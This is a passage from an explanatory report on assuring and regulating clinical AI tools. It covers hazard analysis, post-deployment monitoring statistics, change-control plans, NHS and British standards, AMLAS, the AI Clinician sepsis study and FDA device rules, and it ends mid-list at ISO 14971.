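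Clinicians, machine learning experts and safety engineers mapped the workflow and asked what would happen if the tool's output was missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They found eight hazards and compared them with the developer's own hazard log.

| Hazard | Risk rating | Comparison with development |
|---|---|---|
| H1: The tool clears a slide that contains cancer | Moderate | Risk unchanged |
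| H2: It flags a slide without cancer | Moderate | Risk unchanged |
| H3: It flags the right slide but puts the marker on benign tissue | Minor | Risk reduced by the tissue map |
| H4: The map covers only part of the cancer | Minor | More precise definition |
| H5: The map covers the cancer and some benign tissue | Moderate | More precise definition |
| H6: The map covers only benign tissue | Minor | More precise definition |
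| H7: The Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Moderate | More precise definition |
| H8: The output is late | Minor | Risk unchanged |

H4 to H6 come from the tissue map, which is in the UK and European version but not the FDA-approved one. H7 comes from using the detection and grading modules together. The developer's log already included "false quantification and/or grading for cancer", and Jia and colleagues describe H4 to H7 as refinements of that entry. Their conclusion calls the hazards new, and Paterson and colleagues cite the study as an example of clinical use revealing hazards that designers had not identified, which led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis. "Refinements" seems more accurate. The extra detail is useful because a map that omits part of a tumour can mislead a pathologist in a different way from one that covers healthy tissue.

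One hospital trust's rules introduced another possible cause of harm. The trust did not allow the tool to receive patients' identities, so its staff had to match each result to the right patient afterwards. To prevent mix-ups, the software generated a unique link for each patient. The other trusts connected the tool in different ways, so the developer could not have used a single analysis of this problem for all of them.

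Some of the hazards occurred in practice. On one slide, the marker was on benign tissue and a 0.6 mm area of cancer lay elsewhere. The map showed the cancer but also covered some benign tissue. In an earlier study without the map, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after seeing a misplaced marker. The map therefore seems to be a useful safeguard, though one mistake is too little evidence to estimate how much it reduces the risk.

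Jia and colleagues rated the risks by judgement because they lacked data on how often each hazard occurred. The lowest-level claims in their published safety case still needed evidence from the hospitals. Two of the authors have worked for Paige.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* covers 1,613 cases from the same project, 1,049 of them diagnosed with the tool's help. The trusts introduced the tool in phases. In the second and third phases, pathologists completed and locked their reports before they could see its output. After seeing it, they changed the initial diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and for five of them the change could have affected treatment.

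When pathologists could consult the AI tool while diagnosing prostate cancer, average turnaround was about 30 hours shorter than without it. However, consulting the tool during diagnosis leaves no independent human opinion to compare with its output. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the results as evidence of safe use, but pathologists may use the tool differently after several years.

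### Human scrutiny and the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, considered in its AI Airlock programme how human oversight changes over time. Developers and officials in the programme use real products to test how well existing rules work for medical AI. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA chose seven candidates from 51 applications, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

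| Candidate | Purpose | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from speech | When does documentation become clinical advice? |
| Numan's Nu and Aegis | Support weight loss | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises records when patients leave hospital | How can monitoring and planned updates work together? |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can a developer monitor a tool when patients are rare? |
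| DeepX AI | Prioritises suspicious skin lesions | Does performance differ between skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | Which performance measures are suitable? |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should developers evaluate and update it? |

The Airlock examined all seven with experts at workshops in February 2026. TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler were also tested in controlled and real-world settings. The "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data and did not affect patients' care.

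Workshop participants discussing a tool with a precision of 0.989 said that people may check a tool's output less carefully as they get used to it being right. Jia and colleagues have the same concern about pathologists. Neither study measured whether users' checking changed over time.

The effect could be large. If a tool misses 5% of cancers and clinicians catch 80% of those, one cancer in 100 goes undetected. If the clinicians become less careful and catch only 40%, three in 100 do. The tool's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, would not change, so monitoring the tool alone would not reveal the problem.

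The MHRA's report suggests review time and the extent of users' edits as indirect signs of how carefully they check the system's output. Both are ambiguous. For example, a pathologist may work faster because of practice rather than less careful checking. A hospital could get more direct evidence by including known errors in a training exercise every few months and counting how many the staff catch. The tool's design can also help. The Paige system hides its prediction until the pathologist clicks a button, which makes it easier to form an opinion first.

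### How long it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity

Imagine that a hospital's cancer-detection tool has a sensitivity of 95%, which then falls to 90%. The tool now misses twice as many cancers. To detect the fall, the hospital needs approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

confirmed cancers, where *p*₀ is the original sensitivity and *p*₁ the lower one. The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.90, *n* is about 150.

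If the hospital tests 500 patients a week and 1% have cancer, it sees five cancers a week and needs 30 weeks to detect the fall in sensitivity. In that time the tool misses about 15 cancers, instead of the seven or eight it would have missed before. Smaller falls take much longer to detect.

| Sensitivity falls from 95% to | Confirmed cancers needed | Time at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | About 44 | 9 weeks |
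| 90% | About 150 | 30 weeks |
| 93% | About 820 | Over 3 years |

These figures are approximate because cancers are counted in whole numbers. With 150 cancers, a rule to investigate after 13 misses has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity to 90%. Investigating after 12 misses raises those chances to about 7% and 83%. The hospital has to decide whether it would rather risk an unnecessary investigation or risk missing a real decline.

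Thirty weeks is also optimistic, because someone has to find the cancers that the tool misses. If nobody examines the patients it clears, those cancers may go undetected until symptoms appear, and the tool's measured sensitivity could be close to 100% in the meantime. A team that applies the 5% test to its accumulating results every week also has a much higher overall chance of a false alarm, so it should use a method designed for repeated checks, such as a cumulative sum chart.

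Detecting the fall from 95% to 90% takes even longer in smaller groups. It takes 300 weeks in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients and has the same cancer rate. Good overall results can hide poor performance in such a group, which was the concern about skin tones in the DeepX case.

In all three areas it investigated, the Airlock found that statistically significant change and clinically important change are not the same. The fall to 90% is clinically important from the first week but may not be statistically significant for months. Conversely, if the tool's false positive rate rises from 5% to 5.3%, a year of data from this hospital would probably make the change statistically significant, although it adds only one or two false alarms a week. The hospital should therefore decide how much extra harm would justify action, then work out how many cases it needs to detect that much harm.

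Small weekly samples can also make a model's performance appear to drift. Octopath presented a model with about 91% sensitivity that varied notably from week to week, and attributed the variation to changes in the patient population. MHRA does not report the number of cases. If there were five cancers a week, a single miss would reduce that week's sensitivity from 100% to 80%, so large swings can occur by chance.

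### What to monitor in the meantime

The hospital can check other signals while it collects confirmed cases, but each has a blind spot.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality, scanner settings, patients' ages and rejected inputs | A change in the data, often within days | A change in the correct answer |
| Share of patients flagged | A large rise in false positives, often within a week | A fall in sensitivity |
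| Results on stored cases with known answers | A software or hardware fault, on the day of the test | Changes in new patients |
| Disagreements between the tool and clinicians | Recurring types of error | Errors that clinicians also make or no longer notice |

At 1% prevalence, staff can learn almost nothing about missed cancers from the share of patients flagged. If the tool correctly clears 95% of healthy patients, it flags about 30 of the 500 patients each week. If its sensitivity then falls from 95% to 90%, it flags only one fewer patient every four weeks. But if it starts clearing only 90% of healthy patients, the weekly total rises to about 54, which staff would probably notice.

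The hospital should rerun the stored cases after every software update. If the same digital images produce different results, something in the software or hardware has changed. Rescanning the original glass slides would test the scanner as well.

Checking a random sample of cleared patients is very inefficient because, at the original sensitivity, only about one in 1,900 has a missed cancer. A second reader could instead check patients whose scores were just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common. This would not give a fair estimate of overall sensitivity, but it could reveal a problem sooner.

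Ten similar hospitals could pool their results and reach 150 cancers in three weeks. Pooling works well if a software update affects all of them. If only one hospital has a faulty scanner, the other nine will dilute its results, so the group should also check each hospital's results separately.

Jia and colleagues recommend recording the tool's output, the pathologist's final decision and the reason for any disagreement, and using these records to update the hazard log. The monitoring plan, whether based on the maintain phase of the US defence framework or another method, should also specify who responds to each signal and how. A change in image quality might lead to extra human checks, while a serious failure on stored cases might justify turning the tool off.

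### Agreeing changes in advance

Monitoring may show that the model needs retraining, but changing a medical device can require another regulatory review. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get permission for specified changes when it first applies to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the final US guidance on these plans for devices that contain AI, and follows a December 2024 version.

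The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain the plan's three parts in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The last column below is an invented example for the insulin pump's glucose model.

| Part | Contents | Glucose model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes, how often they may happen, whether they are automatic, and whether they apply to every device | Retrain the model twice a year with new readings from the same sensor, and install it on every pump |
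| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks, monitoring and conditions for restoring the old version | Use unseen test data, and require that large overestimates are no more common than before in any age group |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and possible bias, for each change and for all changes together | Check whether more data from people who record every meal makes predictions worse for those who do not |

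The manufacturer can record a change in its quality system and release the update without a new submission if the change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly. If the change is not in the plan or does not meet a pass mark, the manufacturer must assess it under the FDA's ordinary rules, which will usually mean a new submission. Most changes to the plan itself also need one. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law.

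The guidance gives examples of changes a plan can and cannot cover. Under a plan, the maker of a patient monitor could retrain it to reduce false alarms, but could not add a claim that it predicts a condition. A skin-lesion tool could support more smartphones if their cameras met a minimum specification. Adding thermal imaging, or giving patients direct access to a tool meant for clinicians, would need a new submission.

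If the protocol allows each update to be one percentage point less sensitive than the previous version, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 95% to 90% without any of them failing a test. The protocol should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version that the regulator originally authorised.

The FDA has also proposed guidance on PCCPs for medical devices in general, but it was still a draft in May 2026. The law firm King & Spalding quotes the draft's advice that a plan "should include only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A manufacturer that lists every change it might want would probably struggle to provide convincing tests for them all.

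UK regulations did not provide for PCCPs during the Airlock's second phase. According to MHRA's June 2026 report, draft regulations published since then do, but only for products that need review by an Approved Body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The draft regulations exclude the lowest-risk class of devices and general laboratory tests such as PANProfiler.

PANProfiler's developers used the Airlock to examine how existing rules apply to an update. Version 1.1 performed better than version 1.0 after they improved the data and the model, while its intended purpose, clinical claim and risk class stayed the same. They concluded that current rules could accommodate the update, but wanted clearer guidance on when an improvement counts as a significant change.

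DeepX pointed out that a patient can lose a safeguard even when the model stays the same, for example if a hospital stops asking clinicians to confirm the tool's results. MHRA concluded that the type of technical change alone cannot determine how significant a change is. The assessment also has to consider the tool's purpose, clinical role and autonomy, and how people use it.

The Airlock found that change plans work best when developers link them to monitoring. Safe Summarisation's plan used the same performance measures for both and blocked any update that missed the required thresholds. DeepX explored whether poor results for people with darker skin could trigger retraining under a plan. The developer would have to show that improving results for one group did not worsen them for another, which requires enough confirmed cases from both. UK data on some skin tones are scarce, and the Airlock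 did not settle whether data from other countries or synthetic images could fill the gap.

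## Validating a healthcare product against British and NHS standards

BS 30440 is a voluntary British standard for validating healthcare AI, and an outside auditor can check a product against it. In England, two NHS standards cover how to manage the risks that health IT poses to patients: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. The NHS has also published a supplement on using AMLAS in healthcare. Many products must also comply with medical device law. The government plans to base that law less on one-off approvals, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026).

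### What BS 30440 covers

BS 30440 came out on 25 July 2023. DIN Media's catalogue entry, *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023), lists this 34-page edition as current. BSI, the UK's national standards body, sells the full text for £272. The main free account is *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023). Co-author Haider Husain chaired the panel that wrote the standard, so this account comes from the standard's developers and is not an independent assessment.

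The standard covers five phases of a product's life: inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. It has 18 assessment criteria, each divided into clauses that an auditor can check. A supplier can revisit or overlap phases but must address all 18 criteria at some point.

A diagram in Sujan and colleagues' article summarises the criteria, and the clauses are in the paid text. The article and Future Care Capital's *‘A bit of a wild west’* (2022), an interview with Husain about the draft, also show some of the subjects covered, though the final clauses may differ from the draft. The examples in the last column below are invented.

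| Subject | What the supplier has to address | Possible evidence for a cancer-detection tool |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare need (inception) | Whether the health service needs the tool | Waiting times for scan results at hospitals that might use it |
| Clinical effectiveness (validation) | Whether research supports the tool's effectiveness | A study of the cancers it found and missed |
| Bias | Whom the supplier tested the tool on, and how | Results for each ethnic group, with the number of cancers in each |
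| Human factors (all phases) | How people will work with the tool | Observations of radiologists using it during a normal shift |
| Carbon impact | The product's effect on emissions | Electricity used to train the model and to process each scan |

Husain illustrates bias with a supplier that proves its product effective on 400 people, all of whom happen to be white. Adding a few people from other groups would not help much. If 20 of the 400 were Black and the product gave the right answer for all 20, its error rate for Black patients could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. An evidence file should therefore give the size of each group as well as the results for that group.

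### From self-assessment to outside audit

Sujan and colleagues recommend that developers begin long before an auditor arrives:

1. **Assess the current process.** The developer compares its own way of working with each criterion and notes gaps in the process or the documents.
2. **Write an action plan.** The plan sets out how the developer will close each gap.
3. **Gather evidence during development.** Internal auditors or quality managers work with the development team to organise the evidence in a consistent form.
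4. **Submit to an outside audit.** An external auditor examines the evidence for each criterion.

Patients and other users should take part throughout. The third step is difficult to do after the product is built, because a product can receive a certificate only if its developers followed a process that meets the criteria. A company with a finished tool might still run a new clinical study, but it cannot go back and ask nurses to comment on the first design.

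According to BSI's *Champion safety and ethics*, the auditor needs knowledge of the field and checks for "absolute conformity" with the clauses. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026) compares BS 30440 with two healthcare frameworks that work differently. TEHAI gives products weighted traffic-light scores on 15 points, and hospitals use FAIR-AI to sort products by risk before adopting them. A hospital choosing between two products would probably learn more from scores than from two identical certificates. It would also have to check for itself whether its patients, scanners and staff resemble those in the supplier's evidence.

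The South Korean study *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* criticises BS 30440 for lacking provisions on data management, but it relies on Sujan and colleagues' overview, which does not reproduce the standard's clauses. The University of York's *New draft BSI standard features AAIP research* (2022) notes that the draft standard referred to AMLAS, which devotes a whole stage to data. The criticism therefore needs checking against the clauses themselves.

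Suppliers should also check whether their product is in scope. BSI launched the standard for products that mainly diagnose, treat or help people manage health conditions, which might not include a tool for allocating beds. Sujan and colleagues, however, see it as useful for products outside medical device law, such as software for planning hospital resources. The standard is also written for suppliers that can obtain the design information for their model, which may be impossible if another company built it.

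Husain expected suppliers to adopt BS 30440 only if buyers asked for it. On its web page for the standard, BSI (2023) encourages hospitals to require certification but does not name any certified product or mention a planned revision. Making certification a condition of a contract could exclude every bidder, so a hospital should first find out which auditors offer it and which suppliers have it.

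### DCB0129 and DCB0160

The two clinical risk standards are more pressing for a supplier to the NHS. They date from 2009, and the current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. Together they require the manufacturer and the organisation that will use the product to each carry out a risk assessment of it.

| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Manufacturer | Hospital, GP practice or other care organisation |
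| What it assesses | The product, from design to delivery | The product as local staff will deploy and use it |
| Main tasks | Manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer | Check that the manufacturer meets DCB0129, assess local risks and show that the organisation is managing them |

The clinical safety officer, who must currently be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and decides whether staff can use the system safely. The manufacturer's evidence consists of a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to track each hazard from discovery through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, and to show when entries changed.

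A hospital cannot simply copy the manufacturer's hazard log, because the hospital's own rules and systems can create hazards. At one of the trusts that used the Paige prostate cancer tool, for example, they created a risk of patient mix-ups.

NHS sources differ on how binding the standards are. According to *Clinical risk management standards*, compliance is mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. According to the supporting information for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which normally means they must consider the standards and have a good reason for departing from them. Parliament has changed the law so that new standards can require compliance (since July 2025) and bind IT suppliers directly (since February 2026), but NHS England has yet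 to use these powers for DCB0129 and DCB0160.

A supplier that ignores DCB0129 will struggle to find NHS customers. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells adopters to reject technology that fails to meet the standards.

### What the review may change

NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024. It held 11 focus groups in 2025 and a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Its next step is to publish a response with proposals. The 2018 versions of the standards apply until NHS England replaces them.

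All the focus groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and they found no existing standard that could replace these two. They also identified AI governance and post-deployment monitoring as weak areas, and wanted stricter requirements for riskier products. The consultation questions include whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all, and whether people who are not registered professionals should be able to become clinical safety officers.

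AI may be covered in the guidance instead of the requirements. The consultation's only direct question about AI is in the section on implementation guidance, but NHS England expects to base changes to the requirements mainly on answers to an earlier section. Respondents could propose new AI requirements in that earlier section, but only in answer to a general question about what was missing.

Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, thinks the standards are right but organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026) asks NHS England to involve patients, connect records of digital incidents to national learning, and give clinical safety officers more time, authority and protection. The focus groups had a similar concern and wanted better tracking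 of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply.

### Applying AMLAS to a care pathway

DCB0129 requires a clinical safety case, and AMLAS is one way to write the part about the ML component. The NHS supplement, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), adds advice for healthcare under five themes. Manufacturers need to know AMLAS first, because the supplement does not repeat it.

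The first theme is the safety of the whole care pathway, meaning the technology, the healthcare professionals and the information that passes between them. The supplement suggests ways to produce the system safety requirements that AMLAS starts from. One is SHARD, in which analysts ask the same five questions about each flow of information as Jia and colleagues asked about the prostate tool's output, such as what would happen if it were late. Another is FRAM, which models how people and technology affect one another in normal work. The team may need more than one technique, because a method that finds faulty data may not reveal that a tired doctor will accept the computer's answer.

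The resulting requirements should therefore cover people as well as software. The 2026 paper *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that approaches such as AMLAS do not fully address how clinicians and AI interact during diagnosis. The supplement partly addresses this by calling for requirements on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, but it does not explain how to test those requirements.

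#### Where clinicians take part

Under the second theme, the clinical safety officer or the wider team decides which clinicians to involve and when. The supplement suggests these points.

| AMLAS stage | What clinicians can contribute |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the care pathway and anticipate safety issues in particular uses |
| 2. ML requirements | Identify requirements that depend on the clinical setting, such as what an explanation must contain |
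| 3. Data | Judge whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 6. Deployment | Describe realistic uses and judge whether the component meets its safety requirements in practice |

The list, which is not meant to be complete, leaves out stages 4 and 5, in which developers choose and verify the model. A team would still benefit from involving clinicians in stage 5. Radiologists, for example, know which harmless marks on a scan look like cancer, so they could help choose difficult cases for the verification data.

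#### Metrics and soft constraints

The third theme starts from the point that a tool can perform well overall and still be unsafe. Suppose a test includes 990 common cancers and 10 of a rare type. A tool that finds 960 of the common cancers and none of the rare ones has a sensitivity of 96%, but is useless to patients with the rare type. The team needs to report results for rare conditions separately and, if it has too few cases, limit its claims.

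The supplement calls numerical limits hard constraints and contrasts them with soft constraints such as trust and interpretability. The team may have to judge soft constraints against written, mostly qualitative criteria, which engineers, clinicians and safety specialists should agree on in stages 1 and 2. The team can add soft constraints alongside performance and robustness where the AMLAS argument divides ML safety requirements into types.

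This flexibility carries the risk of setting a safety requirement that a dangerous tool could easily meet, such as "Clinicians trust the tool". A better requirement would be that clinicians reject most of the tool's errors and accept most of its correct results.

#### Drift and bias

The team sets a requirement for drift in stage 2 and provides the evidence in stage 6. The requirement is that a model given unfamiliar data should still be able to make a prediction or else give a safety warning. A bad prediction would satisfy this wording, so the team should specify when a warning is compulsory. A warning might be compulsory for a scan from a type of scanner that was absent from the training data. The supplement gives two different reference numbers for the part of the stage 6 argument that should contain the drift evidence. The team should go by the content of the claims and put the evidence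 where the argument covers performance during use.

The team has to look for bias under each of AMLAS's four properties of data, because bias is not listed as a property itself. Records from the hospital that will use the tool are relevant, but they can contain the effects of past decisions. If doctors there used to send fewer women for a heart scan, for example, the records will label some women with heart disease as healthy, and a model trained on them would learn to miss the disease in women.

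#### Dividing the work

The fifth theme is the move from development to live use. The manufacturer understands the model and the hospital understands the pathway, so they need to agree who will integrate the tool, monitor it and manage changes. The manufacturer must also define the intended use and its limits from the start, so that staff do not gradually extend it. If a manufacturer claims it can integrate and monitor the tool without the hospital's help, the hospital should ask for clear evidence.

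The agreement between the manufacturer and the hospital has to be specific about changes such as a new scanner. The hospital knows when the scanner will arrive, but only the manufacturer may know whether the model can handle its images. The contract could require the hospital to give a month's notice and the manufacturer to test sample images before anyone relies on the results. Each would then record the hazard in its own log, the manufacturer under DCB0129 and the hospital under DCB0160.

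### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree on the best doses. Developers trained the model by reinforcement learning on records of intensive care patients, rewarding it if a patient was alive 90 days after admission and penalising it if the patient had died.

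Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to this model in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Clinical experts used their judgement and earlier research to define four unsafe scenarios, covering too much or too little of each treatment. The researchers then searched 984,269 recorded decision points for patients in each condition. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury, and central venous pressure roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

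| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
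| D | Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

The original model chose the unsafe option less often than doctors in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which was much rarer, the difference was not statistically significant.

To make the model safer, the researchers subtracted 30 points from its reward whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the scenarios. They found this figure by trial and error. The model learns to choose the action with the highest expected total reward, so the penalty makes it less likely to recommend the unsafe dose but does not rule it out. Roughly speaking, the model will still recommend that dose if its expected reward before the penalty is more than 30 points higher than that of any alternative.

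| Who decided | Unsafe decisions | Compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | |
| Original model | 20,079 | 6.6% fewer |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 11.9% fewer |

The original model therefore already accounted for more than half of the improvement over doctors. Retraining removed another 1,150 unsafe decisions, or 5.7% of those that remained. The retrained model recommended more low doses of vasopressors, perhaps because it was treating low blood pressure that the original model would have left untreated.

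The counts for doctors in the four scenarios add up to about 22,489, or 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint. If the higher total is correct, the retrained model made about 16% fewer unsafe decisions than doctors.

#### How strong the evidence is

The comparison with doctors is probably too favourable to the model. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated by doctors tended to be less ill, and some may have been near the end of life. Other patients had conditions that justified unusual treatment, such as certain brain injuries that call for high blood pressure. The doctors knew about these circumstances, but the records often omitted them.

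The results also come from the training data, so under AMLAS the team would still have to test the model on verification data. Festor and colleagues did not cover data management or hospital testing in their AMLAS work, and they did not measure whether the safer recommendations would improve patient outcomes. The study is a useful example of turning hazards into requirements, but it falls well short of a complete safety case.

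It also suggests that a penalty is not enough on its own. Each scenario consists of a few measurements and thresholds, so a short, ordinary program could catch every matching recommendation, provided the measurements were available and correct. The program could withhold the dose and refer the decision to a doctor, so patients who need unusual treatment could still receive it. Retraining would still help by making these interruptions less frequent.

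#### Would doctors stop an unsafe dose?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested the human safeguard directly. The researchers put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each doctor chose doses for six patients, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system, and could then change the doses. The researchers had written all the advice and made it unsafe for two of the six patients. They also asked each doctor whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

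Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including doctors who asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. The doctors looked at unsafe advice more than at safe advice, but did not spend more time on the explanations beside it or go back to the patient's chart.

These rates may be higher than a hospital would see. The unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to notice, and a third of all the advice was unsafe. In the earlier study, the retrained model made an unsafe recommendation at only 1.9% of decision points, or 19 in every 1,000. If doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 16 of these unsafe recommendations, but also about 285 safe ones. Only about one in 19 of their interventions would prevent an unsafe dose, and doctors might become less willing to intervene after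 a few months.

A hospital assessing such a product under DCB0160 could run a smaller version of the experiment with its own staff, using subtler and much rarer errors. It would need many more than six cases per doctor, because if 1.9% of recommendations were unsafe, most doctors would see none in six cases.

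## Meeting medical device rules and proving clinical benefit

The NHS standards apply to many kinds of health IT. If a product is also a medical device, its manufacturer must satisfy device law before selling it. The evidence the manufacturer needs depends on what the product is for and how badly a mistake could hurt someone. Authorisation does not prove clinical benefit, because a regulator can authorise a product before any study has shown that it improves patients' health.

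### When software becomes a medical device

In the US, the EU and the UK, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A program that writes up consultations may therefore become subject to medical device law once its supplier says that it suggests diagnoses. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, some voice products are not medical devices under recent MHRA guidance if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

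US law also excludes some software that advises health professionals. The exclusion applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and the software does not analyse medical images, so a tool that looks for cancer in scans does not qualify.

Models that hospitals build for their own use are harder to fit into medical device rules. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal from Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA. Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

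Once a product counts as a device, its risk class determines who checks the evidence.

| | Lowest risk | Medium risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Class I: usually no submission | Class II: usually a 510(k) submission, which compares the device with one already on the market | Class III: premarket approval, usually with clinical data |
| EU | Class I: the manufacturer declares that it complies | Classes IIa and IIb: a notified body, an independent assessor, checks the evidence | Class III: a notified body checks it more closely |
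| Great Britain | Class I: the manufacturer declares that it complies | Classes IIa and IIb: an Approved Body checks the evidence | Class III: an Approved Body checks it more closely |

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A glucose model inside a pump that sets its own doses is part of a closed-loop system, which the EU puts in Class III. The same model could be in a lower class in an app that only draws a chart.

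Under the 510(k) route, the FDA can find an AI device "substantially equivalent" to one without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its product compares well with an older one, but usually does not have to show that either device makes patients healthier.

### What the FDA's draft guidance recommends

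The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes in detail what a submission for an AI device should contain, but the FDA has not finalised it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had it on the second-tier list.

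Manufacturers preparing a submission now would still do well to follow the draft. The FDA based it on its experience reviewing AI devices, and reviewers can ask for more information whether or not the guidance is final.

| Subject | What the submission should contain |
|---|---|
| Users and workflow | Who installs, operates and maintains the device and who interprets its output, their training, any settings they can change, and how much the device automates compared with current care |
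| Development data | Sources, sites, number of patients and their characteristics |
| Test data | Controls that kept the data away from developers, and reasons why they provide a robust external check |
| Correct answers | How experts established them, how uncertain they are and how much the experts disagreed |
| Subgroups | Results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, site and equipment, with confidence intervals |
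| Labelling | A statement that the device uses AI, what the output means and all known limitations, such as a rare form of a disease with few training cases |
| Monitoring | Tools and instructions for users who need to monitor performance, and the manufacturer's own plan if it relies on monitoring to control a risk |

The draft also includes a table, reproduced in FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), that specifies where each item belongs in the submission. For example, it places details of the development data in the software description and details of the clinical validation data under performance testing.

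Several of the recommendations address ways that a test can overstate a model's performance. One of the FDA's examples is a set of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. A model trained on these photographs can learn to recognise the ruler, and it will pass the test if the test photographs come from clinics that also place rulers beside melanomas. Test data should therefore generally come from different sites from those that supplied the training data.

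Developers may remove incomplete records from their training data, but they should process test data only as the finished device would. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's scans are blurred, and a tool finds 95% of cancers in clear scans and 60% in blurred ones. If the testers delete the blurred scans, they will report a sensitivity of 95%, but the sensitivity in the hospital will be 91.5%, unless the device rejects blurred scans and someone reads them.

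The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation, but three sites can easily miss a problem. If one hospital in five uses a scanner that the tool cannot handle, there is about a 51% chance that three randomly chosen hospitals will include none of them. With ten hospitals, the chance falls to 11%. A manufacturer could do better by listing the scanners on the market and choosing sites that cover them.

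Foreign data raise a similar difficulty, because patients, medical practice and disease rates can differ from those in the US. The FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices.

When the FDA published the draft, it asked companies whether monitoring plans would reduce risk effectively, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes. Monitoring can limit how long a fault harms people, but it can't protect the first patients affected. In the earlier hospital example, staff took 30 weeks to detect that a tool was missing twice as many cancers. A manufacturer should therefore treat monitoring as an addition to premarket evidence.

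### Risk management under ISO 14971

The FDA recommends that manufacturers refer to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The process has six steps:

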